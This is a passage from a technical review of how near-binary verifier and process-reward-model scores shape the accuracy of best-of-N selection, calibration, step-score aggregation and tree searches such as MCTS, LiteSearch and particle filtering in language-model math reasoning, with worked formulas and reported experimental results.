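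Finer scores can help only on problems where the tied group contains both right and wrong solutions, and the overall precision of the top bin doesn't show how common those problems are. A precision of 0.66 across many problems could mean that every problem has a mixture of right and wrong solutions at the top, as in the example above. It could also mean that the tied solutions are all correct on 66% of problems and all wrong on the rest, in which case no tie-breaker could improve the results.

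### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows what happens as a verifier's acceptance threshold changes. It plots T, the share of correct solutions accepted, against F, the share of wrong solutions accepted. The strictest thresholds are at the bottom left, and the area under the curve is the AUROC. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for a given problem, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on this curve and on p:

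$$P_N = 1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF,$$

$$\psi(F)=(1-p)(1-F)+p\,(1-T(F)).$$

The integral measures how often a wrong solution wins. If a share F of the other wrong solutions would outscore a given wrong solution, a random solution scores below it with probability ψ(F), and all N − 1 competitors do so with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). The integral averages this second probability over all wrong solutions, and N(1 − p) is the expected number of wrong solutions in the sample.

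For N = 2, the formula reduces to

$$P_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times\text{AUROC}.$$

The AUROC is 0.85 with one top bin and 0.882 with the good split, which gives the 0.45 and 0.46 in the table. For large N, the area hardly matters and the slope of the curve at its origin, T′(0), takes over. If the curve starts at (0, 0), the limit is

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P_N = \frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p+1-p}.$$

If the ROC curve instead starts above zero, so that some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, accuracy approaches 1. With one top bin, the slope is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and the formula gives the ceiling of 0.66. With the good split, the slope is 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 and the ceiling is 0.84. A rise of only 0.032 in AUROC can therefore come with an accuracy gain of 17 percentage points at N = 16.

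A verifier that gives only two scores has an ROC curve with a single corner, at (0.2, 0.9) in the example. Dorner and colleagues show that breaking ties at random has the same effect as joining the points of the curve with straight lines. The slope is therefore constant from the origin to the corner. A stricter rule can only discard some of the accepted solutions at random, which leaves the precision at 0.66. The split adds a second corner, at (0.04, 0.5), and makes the first segment steeper.

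The ceiling also applies to rejection sampling, which draws solutions one at a time until the verifier accepts one. Its accuracy is the precision at the chosen threshold, and it needs 1/s samples on average. With one top bin, it reaches 0.66 after an average of 2.4 samples, while best-of-4 reaches only 0.58. With the good split, accepting only the upper part gives 0.84 after an average of 5.6 samples, compared with 0.77 for best-of-8. Dorner and colleagues proved that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases from left to right). However, the number of samples varies, and drawing them in parallel is harder.

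A common summary of a binary verifier, Youden's index J, can point the wrong way here. It is t − f, or 0.7 for the single top bin. A verifier that accepted only the upper part of the good split would have a J of just 0.46, but a higher ceiling. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, give a formula that explains why. When the selection may move as far as it likes from the language model's usual output, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is

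$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{p}{s}\,J\right).$$

The strict verifier has a lower J, but its J is divided by a much smaller acceptance rate s. The shortfall is 0.34 for the lenient verifier and 0.16 for the strict one.

### Small samples do not reveal the ceiling

A near-binary reward model may still have small differences between scores, such as 0.998 and 0.999. These differences determine the shape of the ROC curve between the origin and the corner, which is hard to infer from results at small N. In the table, the single top bin and the good split differ by only one percentage point at N = 2.

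Dorner and colleagues proved a more general version of this. For any verifier whose best-of-N accuracy levels off below 1, and any number n, there are other verifiers with almost the same accuracy for every N up to n, but whose accuracy approaches 0 or 1 as N grows further. Testing best-of-4 therefore can't show what best-of-64 would achieve, unless something else is known about the highest scores.

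Their experiments show the same pattern. They sampled 1,000 solutions to each of a few GSM8K questions and had Qwen3 and Llama models rate every solution from 0 to 10. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for every verifier up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across all of GSM8K, verifiers based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B gave equal accuracy with few samples but different accuracy with more.

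The formulas matched simulated accuracy closely, but the researchers used the same 1,000 solutions to estimate the ROC curves and run the simulations. The match therefore confirms the formulas but doesn't show that they could forecast accuracy on new solutions.

Forecasting is harder. In Iyengar's work with the software patches, predictions from the binned formula were off by 3.3 percentage points on average, while a simple power-law curve was off by 1.6. The formula was very sensitive to the highest scores. When Iyengar replaced the measured distribution of those scores with the tails of a bell curve, a 5-point overestimate became a 7-point underestimate.

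### What calibration can do to a ranking

Because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, a strictly increasing calibration map can't change its accuracy at any N. The ROC curve stays the same too, since every threshold on the old scores has an equivalent threshold on the new ones.

In the example with one top bin, calibration might turn a score of 0.99 into 0.66 and a score of 0.01 into 0.05. The new scores would be perfectly calibrated, but best-of-N accuracy would still level off at 0.66.

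A standard decomposition of cross-entropy separates the two problems. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, write the expected loss as

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \text{calibration error} + \text{refinement}.$$

Here the calibration error measures how far the scores are from the true frequencies, and the refinement term is the uncertainty about correctness that remains once the score is known. Perfect calibration removes the first term, but no function of the score can reduce the second. In the example, the refinement term is 0.55 bits with one top bin and 0.51 bits with the good split.

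Some calibration methods use maps that are not strictly increasing, and these can create ties. Isotonic regression is the main example. It sorts the calibration data by score and finds new scores r_1, …, r_n that solve

$$\min_{r}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-r_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_n,$$

where y_i is 1 if solution i is correct and 0 if not. The constraint allows neighbouring scores to become equal. Whenever a lower-scoring group has a higher success rate than the group above it, the algorithm merges them and gives both their average.

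Suppose six solutions have distinct scores and, from lowest to highest, their outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth outcomes are in the wrong order, so the algorithm gives both solutions 0.5. This reduces the six distinct scores to three values: 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The two highest-scoring solutions now tie at 1, because both were correct and 1 minimizes their squared error. A small calibration set can therefore create new ties at the top of the scale, where ties affect best-of-N the most.

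These ties can still raise the AUROC. Berta and colleagues proved that, on the calibration data, isotonic regression replaces the ROC curve with its convex hull, meaning the lowest concave curve on or above it, so the AUROC stays the same or rises. With the six solutions, it rises from 0.89 to 0.94.

Isotonic regression would merge the two parts of the badly split top bin in the table again, raising the limit from 0.30 to 0.66. Putting the better part on top would raise the limit to 0.77, but isotonic regression cannot do that. The guarantee also covers only the data used for fitting, pooled over problems. On a new problem, two scores that isotonic regression merges might have ranked the solutions correctly.

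*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that isotonic regression recovers the true probabilities if the original scores rank examples as well as possible.

Calibration can't undo ties created by rounding either. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes such ties in document-ranking models too. These limits apply to any map whose only input is the old score. A method that also takes the solution as input can separate ties and reverse rankings. Park and colleagues' calibration method is one example, because it retrains the reward model's output layer. Calling the same judge repeatedly also adds information. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 calls reduced ties from 26.7% of comparisons to 5.5%.

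### Combining step scores

Applying an increasing function to scores preserves their order but can change the order of their averages, so it can change how solutions rank when a rule averages a process reward model's step scores. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) compares several rules for combining step scores, including the mean probability and the mean log-odds. The mean log-odds rule averages log(r/(1 − r)) over the steps, where r is a step's score, and converts the result back to a probability.

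Suppose solution A has steps at 0.99 and 0.60, and solution B has two steps at 0.80. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides the log-odds of every score by the same number. The table shows the combined scores before and after dividing by 2:

| Rule | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.795 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Mean log-odds, converted back | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
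| Product | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Before scaling, B wins on mean probability and A wins on mean log-odds. After scaling, A also wins on mean probability and on the product, even though the individual steps keep the same order. B still has the higher minimum, because the lowest step score stays the lowest under any increasing map.

*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys rules that depend only on how the scores rank. The most prominent ones use only minimums, maximums and the selection of a particular input, such as the last step's score. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) adds that, if the order of the inputs doesn't matter, each of these rules returns the value at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the second lowest or, for an odd number of values, the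 median. These results assume that every step's score goes through the same calibration map. If early and late steps have separate maps, calibration can change which solution wins even under the minimum.

Averaging log-odds is risky when scores are saturated because log-odds magnify differences near 0 and 1. A solution with steps at 0.9999 and 0.10 gets a combined score of 0.97 and ranks ahead of a solution with two steps at 0.95. If a score rounds to exactly 1, its log-odds are infinite.

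The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a product or minimum makes sense when each score is the probability that the step itself is correct. If each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, the last one already reflects the earlier steps, and multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly. In the paper's best-of-N experiments, the last score worked best for reward models trained on rollout labels, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found a similar difference.

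The rule for combining step scores also affects how a search responds to missing steps. The product favours shorter solutions, because removing any step that scores below 1 raises it. The geometric mean corrects for length. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) deleted necessary steps from solutions while keeping the reward model fixed. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the selection flipped more often under the product than under the geometric mean.

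### Independent solutions to one problem

The formulas assume that solutions to the same problem are independent, and duplicates break this assumption. If 16 solutions are four different ones copied four times each, best-of-16 is no better than best-of-4. With the good split, the accuracy of best-of-16 would then be 0.64 instead of 0.83. Beam search and MCTS produce related candidates by design, because many share their opening steps.

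The formulas also apply to one problem at a time, so using averages for a whole benchmark can give the wrong answer, even if the verifier is equally good on every problem. Suppose p is 0.55 on half of the problems and 0.05 on the other half, with t and f still at 0.9 and 0.2. The average p is still 0.3, but the ceilings are 0.85 and 0.19, which average 0.52 instead of the 0.66 computed from the average p.

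Iyengar reports a similar effect in real samples, before any verifier is involved. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96% of the time. With the success rates measured for each problem, the figure is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The binned formula gives the expected success probability of the selected partial solution if each bin's precision is replaced with the average success probability of the partial solutions in that bin. This covers only a single choice, whereas beam search keeps several partial solutions at once and chooses again after every step, from candidates that depend on its earlier choices. The value of keeping two partial solutions depends on whether they tend to fail together, which cannot be determined from their individual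 scores or the ROC curve.

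## How tree-search rules respond to uniformly high early scores

A tree search has the least information when it makes its first choices, and many of GenPRM's scores at that stage are close to 1. Depending on the search rule, high early scores can make a search keep adding alternatives, follow a single branch to its end, or lose almost all its candidates in one step. The scale of the scores also matters, because some rules behave very differently when the same scores are written as odds instead of probabilities.

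The published formulas are precise enough to calculate these reactions by hand. The worked examples below use invented scores and do not come from the papers.

### Dividing effort between near-equal branches

Miyamoto and colleagues write the PUCT rule for moving from a node p to one of its children s as

$$\text{PUCT}(p,s) = \frac{W(s)}{m_s} + c\,P(s \mid p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}}.$$

Here m_s is the number of nodes in the subtree that starts at s, and W(s) is the sum of their scores, so the first term is the branch's average score. The second term is the exploration bonus, with a constant c and a prior weight P(s | p) for each child, and it shrinks as the branch grows. Since the search always moves to the child with the highest total, the totals of competing children stay roughly equal over time.

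Suppose two branches average 0.99 and 0.97, their priors are both 0.5, c is √2, and they contain 100 nodes between them. Their totals are equal when

$$0.99 + \frac{1.52}{\sqrt{m_1}} = 0.97 + \frac{1.52}{\sqrt{m_2}}, \qquad m_1 + m_2 = 100.$$

The solution is about 55 nodes in the first branch and 45 in the second. With averages of 0.9 and 0.6, the numbers are about 89 and 11.

Splitting search effort evenly between two branches does no harm if they are equally good. But if their success probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, and the reward model scores both near 1, almost half the effort goes to the worse branch.

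A smaller constant makes the search more selective. Wei and colleagues list values from 1 to 4 as typical for mathematics, although the exact form of the bonus varies between systems. With the formula above, the splits are:

| Constant c | Averages of 0.99 and 0.97 | Averages of 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 to 43 | 93 to 7 |
| √2 | 55 to 45 | 89 to 11 |
| 4 | 52 to 48 | 72 to 28 |

Miyamoto and colleagues also tried an exploration constant of √0.1 for ordinary MCTS, which would split visits between the near-tied branches 69 to 31, but √2 gave the best accuracy in their tuning runs.

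The priors in the same work add little. They are a softmax of the children's own scores, so a child that scores 1 gets at most 2.7 times the prior of a child that scores 0. If those scores equal the branch averages, the two splits for c = √2 become 56 to 44 and 93 to 7.

MCTS can still separate branches that start out tied, because it averages over descendants. With near-binary scores, a branch's average is roughly the share of its nodes that the reward model accepted. Two branches may both begin with a score of 1, but if the reward model later accepts nine of ten nodes in one and six of ten in the other, their averages become 0.9 and 0.6. The search has to generate and score those extra nodes before this difference appears.

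Passing the maximum up the tree would remove this benefit, since a single node with a score of 1 sets the value of the whole branch to 1. Wei and colleagues report that averages or sums are usual in mathematics, while maximums are usual in code generation, where solutions can be checked reliably by running tests.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced a search with no exploration bonus, called REBASE (reward balanced search). It samples N first steps, scores them, and divides a budget of B continuations among all the nodes at the current depth. A node with score R_j gets

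$$W_j = \text{Round}\!\left(B\,\frac{\exp(R_j/T)}{\sum_k \exp(R_k/T)}\right)$$

continuations. The budget B starts at N and falls as solutions finish. The temperature T, which was 0.1 in the experiments, controls how strongly the allocation favours high scores.

When REBASE divides 32 continuations between two nodes, scores of 0.99 and 0.97 give 18 and 14, while scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 30 and 2. But REBASE begins with many nodes, and if 32 first steps all score about 0.99, each gets one continuation. The search is then the same as sampling 32 independent solutions until scores spread out at a later step and it starts to prune.

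If 12 of the 32 first steps score 0.01 instead, they get no continuations, and the other 20 are allotted 1.6 each. The formula rounds 1.6 up to 2, which makes 40 in total, so a program that must stay within its budget has to drop eight continuations by some other rule, and the choice is arbitrary because the scores are tied.

### When high scores lead to more branches

Ordinary MCTS, as Miyamoto and colleagues ran it, gives each node it expands two children and never adds more. Their own method, budget-guided MCTS, can return to a node and add another child. It also changes the selection rule as tokens run out. Its control variable is the share of the token budget that remains:

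$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{token budget}}.$$

The selection score for an existing child is

$$\text{BG-PUCT}(p,s,\rho) = \frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{x}\tilde{Q}(x,\rho) + \rho\,c\,P(s \mid p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}},$$

$$\tilde{Q}(x,\rho) = Q(x) + \kappa\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{d(x)}{\hat{d}}.$$

The sum runs over the nodes x in the child's subtree. Q(x) is the score of node x, d(x) is its depth, and d̂ is the average depth at which this search has found answers so far (or the greatest depth reached, if it has found none). As the remaining budget shrinks, the exploration bonus shrinks and the depth bonus grows. Nodes that already contain an answer get no depth bonus. κ defaults to 1.

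When scores are nearly tied, the depth bonus can outweigh the differences between them. If answers typically appear at depth 8, then halfway through the budget a branch whose nodes are one step deeper on average gains 0.5 × 1/8, or about 0.06. That is about three times the gap between average scores of 0.99 and 0.97.

The option of adding a child to p competes with the existing children through a score of its own:

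$$E_{\text{gen}}(p,\rho) = \mu(p) + \lambda\,\rho\,\sigma^2(p),$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the children's own scores and λ is 1 by default. These are the scores that the children received when the search created them, and they ignore everything that happened further down. The selection score for an existing child, in contrast, averages over its whole subtree.

Suppose p has two children that both scored 1.0, and each now heads a ten-node subtree that averages 0.5. At the start of the budget, where ρ is about 1, the options compare as follows:

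$$\text{add a third child: } 1.0 + 0 = 1.0$$

$$\text{deepen an existing child: } 0.5 + \sqrt{2}\times 0.5\times\sqrt{\frac{\ln 21}{10}} \approx 0.89$$

The search adds a third child. If the two children had scored 0.5 and their subtrees were the same, the widening score would be 0.5 and the search would deepen one of them instead.

If the third child also scores 1.0, its small subtree gives it a large exploration bonus and a total of about 1.83, so the search extends it next. But if its first four descendants score 0.5, its total drops to 0.98 and the search adds a fourth child. As long as new steps score near 1 and their continuations do not, the search keeps adding children to p after exploring a few nodes under each.

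If every node in the subtrees also scored 1.0, each existing child would have an average of 1.0 plus a positive bonus. This always exceeds a widening score of 1.0, so the rule would choose an existing child over widening. The rule therefore widens when later scores fall below early ones, which happens when an early score is too high and later scores are more realistic.

Miyamoto and colleagues multiply the variance by ρ to discourage widening late in the search. But when all the children score 1, their variance is zero, so their widening score stays at 1.0 until the budget runs out, and only the depth bonus can make the search switch to deepening. If the nodes in the two ten-node subtrees are on average halfway to the typical answer depth, widening scores higher until the budget runs out. If they are three-quarters of the way there, deepening scores higher once the search has used about 31%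 of its tokens.

The variance term was meant to add branches where the existing children disagree. With binary scores it can't do this well. If a share a of the children scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the widening score at the start is

$$a + a(1-a) = 1-(1-a)^2,$$

which is highest when all of them scored 1. Two children that disagree completely give 0.75.

Adaptive Branching MCTS (AB-MCTS), introduced in *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), can also add children without limit. In the original version, every node is a complete answer, and a child is a revision of its parent. At each node, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the score each possible action would bring. It then uses Thompson sampling, drawing one number at random from each distribution and taking the action with the highest draw. An action with little data has a wide distribution, so the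 algorithm sometimes chooses it even when its average is low.

One variant, AB-MCTS-A, first chooses between generating a new answer and continuing with the existing ones. Its Beta version describes each option by a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters:

$$\alpha = 0.5 + \sum_n r_n, \qquad \beta = 0.5 + \sum_n (1-r_n),$$

where the r_n are the scores observed for that option so far. Scores near 1 push the distribution towards 1.

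Suppose the search has generated some new answers from a node but has not yet revised any of them. The chance that it generates yet another one, instead of revising, is:

| New answers so far | All scored 1 | All scored 0.5 | All scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 81% | 50% | 19% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 11% |

Each high score for a new answer makes the search more likely to generate another, so the tendency reinforces itself while revision stays untested. Revisions that score well would bring the odds of the two options closer together again, but revisions that score worse make new answers even more likely. For example, after three new answers that scored 1 and ten revisions that averaged 0.5, the chance of another new answer is about 95%.

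The Gaussian version of AB-MCTS-A starts with an estimate of 0 for both generating a new answer and refining an existing one. Three new answers that score 1 raise the estimate for generating to 0.75, so this version also tends to widen the search.

The other variant, AB-MCTS-M, reacts less strongly and in the opposite direction. It models the score of an answer in group j, made up of one child and all its revisions, as

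$$r = \alpha_j + \sigma_y\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_j = \mu_\alpha + \sigma_\alpha\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where the ε terms are standard normal noise. A new answer would start a new group, so its predicted score comes from the overall mean μ_α, and the prior distribution for that mean is centred on 0.5. With few observations, the prior holds the prediction for a new answer below 1 even if all the existing answers scored 1.

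AB-MCTS-M estimates all of these quantities by simulation, but fixing both spreads at 0.1 allows a rough calculation. After three unrevised answers, the chance of generating a fourth is then about 22% if they all scored 1, 28% if they all scored 0.5, and 35% if they all scored 0. Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that the priors may need tuning when the range of scores varies a lot. One reason to tune them is that the two variants respond in opposite ways to the same three scores.

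### When high scores lead straight down

LiteSearch treats a high score as a reason to try fewer alternatives. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LiteSearch*, select the node with the highest value anywhere in the tree, with an optional bonus for progress towards an answer that is off by default. A node with value v at depth d may have at most

$$b = \min\!\left(\left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\epsilon)}{d\,\log(1-v)} \right\rceil,\; B\right)$$

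children, with ε = 0.9 and B = 10 by default.

Without the depth d, the fraction has a simple meaning. If each child independently leads to a correct answer with probability v, then b children include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − v)^b. Setting this to 0.9 and solving for b gives the fraction. Dividing by d then allows fewer children at deeper nodes. The limits are:

| Value v | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 |
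|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the first steps all score 0.99, LiteSearch picks one and extends it through a chain of single children until it reaches an answer. It stops there if the answer's value is above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the original experiments and 0.9 in those of Miyamoto and colleagues. With saturated scores, LiteSearch comes close to rejection sampling, and its accuracy depends largely on the precision of the top scores.

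The rule also makes mistakes hard to repair. Suppose a chain of steps scores 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. The search should try another continuation of the second step, but the rule allows that step only one child, the faulty third step, which can itself have ten. If the second step's true chance of success were 0.3 and it had been scored accordingly, the formula would have allowed it four children.

Scores near 0 have the opposite effect, because nearly every node may then have ten children and the search spreads out before it reaches an answer. Miyamoto and colleagues give this explanation for LiteSearch's behaviour on physics problems.

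If a score v is exactly 1, the logarithm of 1 − v is minus infinity, the fraction is 0, and the formula allows the node no children. A program that computes scores in a low-precision format could often produce scores of exactly 1, so it needs to cap them slightly below 1.

Wang and colleagues designed the rule for a value network whose scores varied. They trained the network with squared error to predict whether the final answer would be correct. In one of their examples, the steps of a correct solution scored 0.33, 0.49 and 0.97, and the first step of a wrong solution scored 0.62. At depth 1, the rule allows six children for a value of 0.33 and three for a value of 0.62.

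They also knew that early values were less reliable, and added a correction. The system first writes one solution greedily, always taking the most probable token, and then mixes that solution's value v̂ into the value of every node:

$$v' = \frac{v + \hat{v}/d}{1 + 1/d}.$$

At depth 1 this is a simple average of the two values. If a first step scores 0.99 but the greedy solution scores only 0.2, the corrected value is about 0.6 and the step may have up to three children instead of one. At depth 4 the same scores would give a corrected value of 0.83, and the limit would again be one child.

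The correction can restore some breadth at the top of the tree, but it never changes the ranking of nodes at the same depth. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off the greedy solution to keep their token counts comparable, which would also have removed the correction.

### When a few candidates take over

Particle filtering depends on score sizes more directly than any of the tree searches, because it turns them into the chance that each partial solution survives. Suppose two partial solutions score 0.999 and 0.9. The two scores are close as probabilities, but the odds of success that they imply are 999 to 1 and 9 to 1. The table compares the weights that these two scores would get under four rules, and does the same for one promising and one poor candidate:

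| Weight | 0.999 against 0.9 | 0.99 against 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 1.11 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| exp(score) | 1.10 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| exp(score/0.1), as in REBASE | 2.7 to 1 | 18,000 to 1 |
| Odds, score/(1 − score) | 111 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |

Weighting by exponentiated probabilities gives the two good candidates, which score 0.999 and 0.9, a 52% and a 48% chance at each draw. Weighting by odds gives them a 99% and a 1% chance, so the second will probably disappear. If the difference between their scores is mostly noise, weighting by odds discards a good candidate for no reason. However, exponentiated probabilities barely penalise a candidate that the reward model scores near 0.

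The odds rule is easy to apply by accident. The softmax in particle filtering exponentiates its input. A reward model's logit is the log-odds of its score, so exponentiating it gives the odds. Two programs can therefore use the same reward model and resampling step but weight particles differently because only one converts the logit to a probability first.

Published descriptions suggest that the reward model's scores are probabilities. In Puri and colleagues' algorithm, the reward model outputs the probability that a step is acceptable, and a softmax over these outputs gives the resampling probabilities. Giannone also reads the score as a probability, but treats it as an unnormalised log-likelihood and exponentiates it. Red Hat Research Quarterly, a company research magazine, also describes softmax resampling.

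Neither paper's softmax follows from its probability model. If the score is the probability of acceptance, standard particle filtering multiplies a particle's weight by the score. Puri and colleagues also give this update in their text, but then exponentiate the result. Exponentiating hardly changes the ratio of weights between two high-scoring candidates, as the first two rows of the table show, but it reduces the ratio between a high-scoring candidate and a rejected one from 99 to 2.7.

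One detail in Giannone's work is hard to square with exponentiated probabilities. A common measure of collapse is the normalised effective sample size, which for N particles with normalised weights w_i is

$$\text{ESS}_n = \frac{1}{N\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when all weights are equal and 1/N when one particle has all the weight. Exponentiated probabilities differ by at most a factor of e, which gives the measure a floor:

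$$\text{ESS}_n \ge \frac{4e}{(1+e)^2} \approx 0.79.$$

Giannone's method for preventing collapse, entropic particle filtering, takes effect only when this measure is at or below 0.5. One round of weighting by exponentiated probabilities cannot bring it that low, so either the scores entered the softmax on a wider scale, such as log-odds, or the weights built up over several steps. Weighting by odds can do it in one round. For example, if one particle in four scores 0.999 and the others score 0.9, the measure is 0.26.

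Collapse can also happen slowly under the gentler rule, because small advantages compound. If one family of partial solutions scores 0.999 at every step and another scores 0.9, the first grows relative to the second by a factor of 1.10 per step. After 25 steps, the first has about 12 particles for each one in the second.

Resampling drops some candidates even when their scores are exactly tied. When 16 particles have equal weights and the program draws 16 replacements independently, only about 10 of the originals are selected. If this repeats at every step, chance alone will leave all 16 particles descended from a single first step after about 30 steps.

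Systematic resampling, which Giannone uses, avoids this loss. It spaces the draws evenly instead of making them independently, so when all particles have equal weights, it copies each exactly once. Tied scores then leave the set of partial solutions unchanged, and the search continues as if it were sampling each one separately.

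## What search runs show when the reward model is held fixed

The formula for a search shows how it will react to near-tied scores, but not how much accuracy it will lose as a result. Several groups have each measured accuracy by running different searches with the same language model and reward model. Only Miyamoto and colleagues describe their reward model's scores as near-binary. The other groups used reward models that overestimate success or track it weakly, so their results are less direct evidence about near-binary scores.

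### Budget-guided search with GenPRM

Miyamoto and colleagues used GenPRM-7B to score every node in their mathematics runs. Three open-weight language models wrote the solutions, and the test problems were the 134 hardest in MATH500 and the 60 from AIME 2024 and 2025. Each search had a budget of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem and submitted the finished answer with the highest score. The budget counts only tokens written by the language model, not GenPRM's written analyses.

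The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three budgets. Repeated sampling is best-of-N with as many complete solutions as the budget allows. For LiteSearch, the table shows the better of two versions.

| Search | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen3-32B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy solution | 22.4 | 49.3 | 73.1 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
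| Repeated sampling | 42.7 | 66.6 | 76.5 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 28.5 |
| Ordinary MCTS | 39.0 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 27.8 |
| AB-MCTS-M, one step per node | 17.1 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 0.7 | 11.3 | 23.0 |
| LiteSearch | 28.1 | 54.5 | 73.7 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 26.3 |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 43.4 | 69.1 | 79.8 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 31.1 |

With GenPRM's scores, ordinary MCTS did worse in five of the six columns than repeated sampling, which writes separate solutions and picks the top-scoring one. Budget-guided MCTS came first in all six columns, but its lead over repeated sampling was only 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

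Leads of this size are close to the noise, since one AIME problem is worth 1.7 points. Miyamoto and colleagues also ran budget-guided MCTS once at each of twelve settings on MATH500, using Qwen2.5-7B and a budget of 20,000 tokens. Accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 70.9% with no smooth pattern. All twelve settings beat the 65.7% that ordinary MCTS reached with the same budget, which makes the advantage over ordinary MCTS more credible than any single figure.

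One beam search run kept five partial solutions and wrote ten continuations of each. It reached 32.8% with 10,000 tokens and 59.7% with 30,000, compared with 66.2% and 71.1% for budget-guided MCTS. The token budget is a simpler explanation for much of this gap than beam search's inability to return to a node it has dropped. If a step takes 50 tokens, the 50 continuations use 2,500 tokens, and a budget of 10,000 runs out after four steps.

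### Which part of the method helped

Budget-guided MCTS adds three things to ordinary MCTS. The exploration bonus shrinks as tokens run out, deeper nodes gain a growing bonus, and the search can add new children to old nodes. Miyamoto and colleagues tested all eight combinations of these changes on MATH500 with two language models. Averaging their results over budgets and over the other two changes gives the effect of each one in percentage points:

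| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking exploration bonus | +4.5 | +3.2 |
| Growing depth bonus | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| Adding children to old nodes | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Most of the gain came from the shrinking exploration bonus. Near-tied scores could explain this, since a smaller bonus lets the search commit to one branch. But nobody repeated the test with a reward model that gives more finely graded scores, so the same change might help just as much when scores are further apart.

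The two smaller effects may be noise. The version without widening scored 67.5% in the main test with Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 tokens, but what appears to be a separate run of the same version scored 61.9%. Widening without the other two changes lowered average accuracy for both models.

### The shapes of the trees

Ordinary MCTS kept branching near the root until it ran out of tokens. In one example that Miyamoto and colleagues illustrate, it never reached a correct answer, while budget-guided MCTS explored broadly at first, then followed a few branches deeper and found a correct answer.

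AB-MCTS-M built the shallowest trees. With Llama-3.1-8B and 30,000 tokens per problem, it produced about nine finished answers across all 60 AIME problems, compared with 916 for ordinary MCTS. Even a modest tendency to widen can cause this, because the choice between adding a new child and going deeper recurs at every level. If the chance of adding a new child were 22% at each node, only 14% of passes would get through eight levels. Shallow trees do little harm when every node is a complete solution, which is the setting AB-MCTS was designed for. In that setting, Miyamoto and colleagues found that its accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 rose from 17.1% to 32.6%.

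In mathematics, GenPRM's high early scores led LiteSearch to search deeper into the tree. It reached answers quickly, often stopped before using all its tokens, and had low accuracy. In physics, where early rollout scores were often near 0, it widened the tree instead and finished far fewer solutions. Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that searches that depend heavily on intermediate scores are sensitive to the scale of those scores. However, the two sets of runs also differed in subject, and the team switched off early stopping in physics.

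The physics runs also reversed the ranking of ordinary MCTS and repeated sampling. MCTS averaged 23.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and 32.6% with Qwen3-32B, while repeated sampling averaged 14.7% and 24.0%. But the rollout scores used the reference answers, so the tree searches got hints that would not be available in practice. Repeated sampling got no such hints because it chose its answer by majority vote.

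Budget-guided MCTS finished answers on fewer problems than some other searches, but more of its finished nodes were correct. With Llama-3.1-8B on AIME and a 30,000-token budget, 46% of its finished nodes (414) were correct, compared with 16% for ordinary MCTS and 5% for repeated sampling. Many of the 414 are probably variations on the same few solutions, because the submitted answer was right on only about six problems and the search can extend a finished node by prompting the model to think again.

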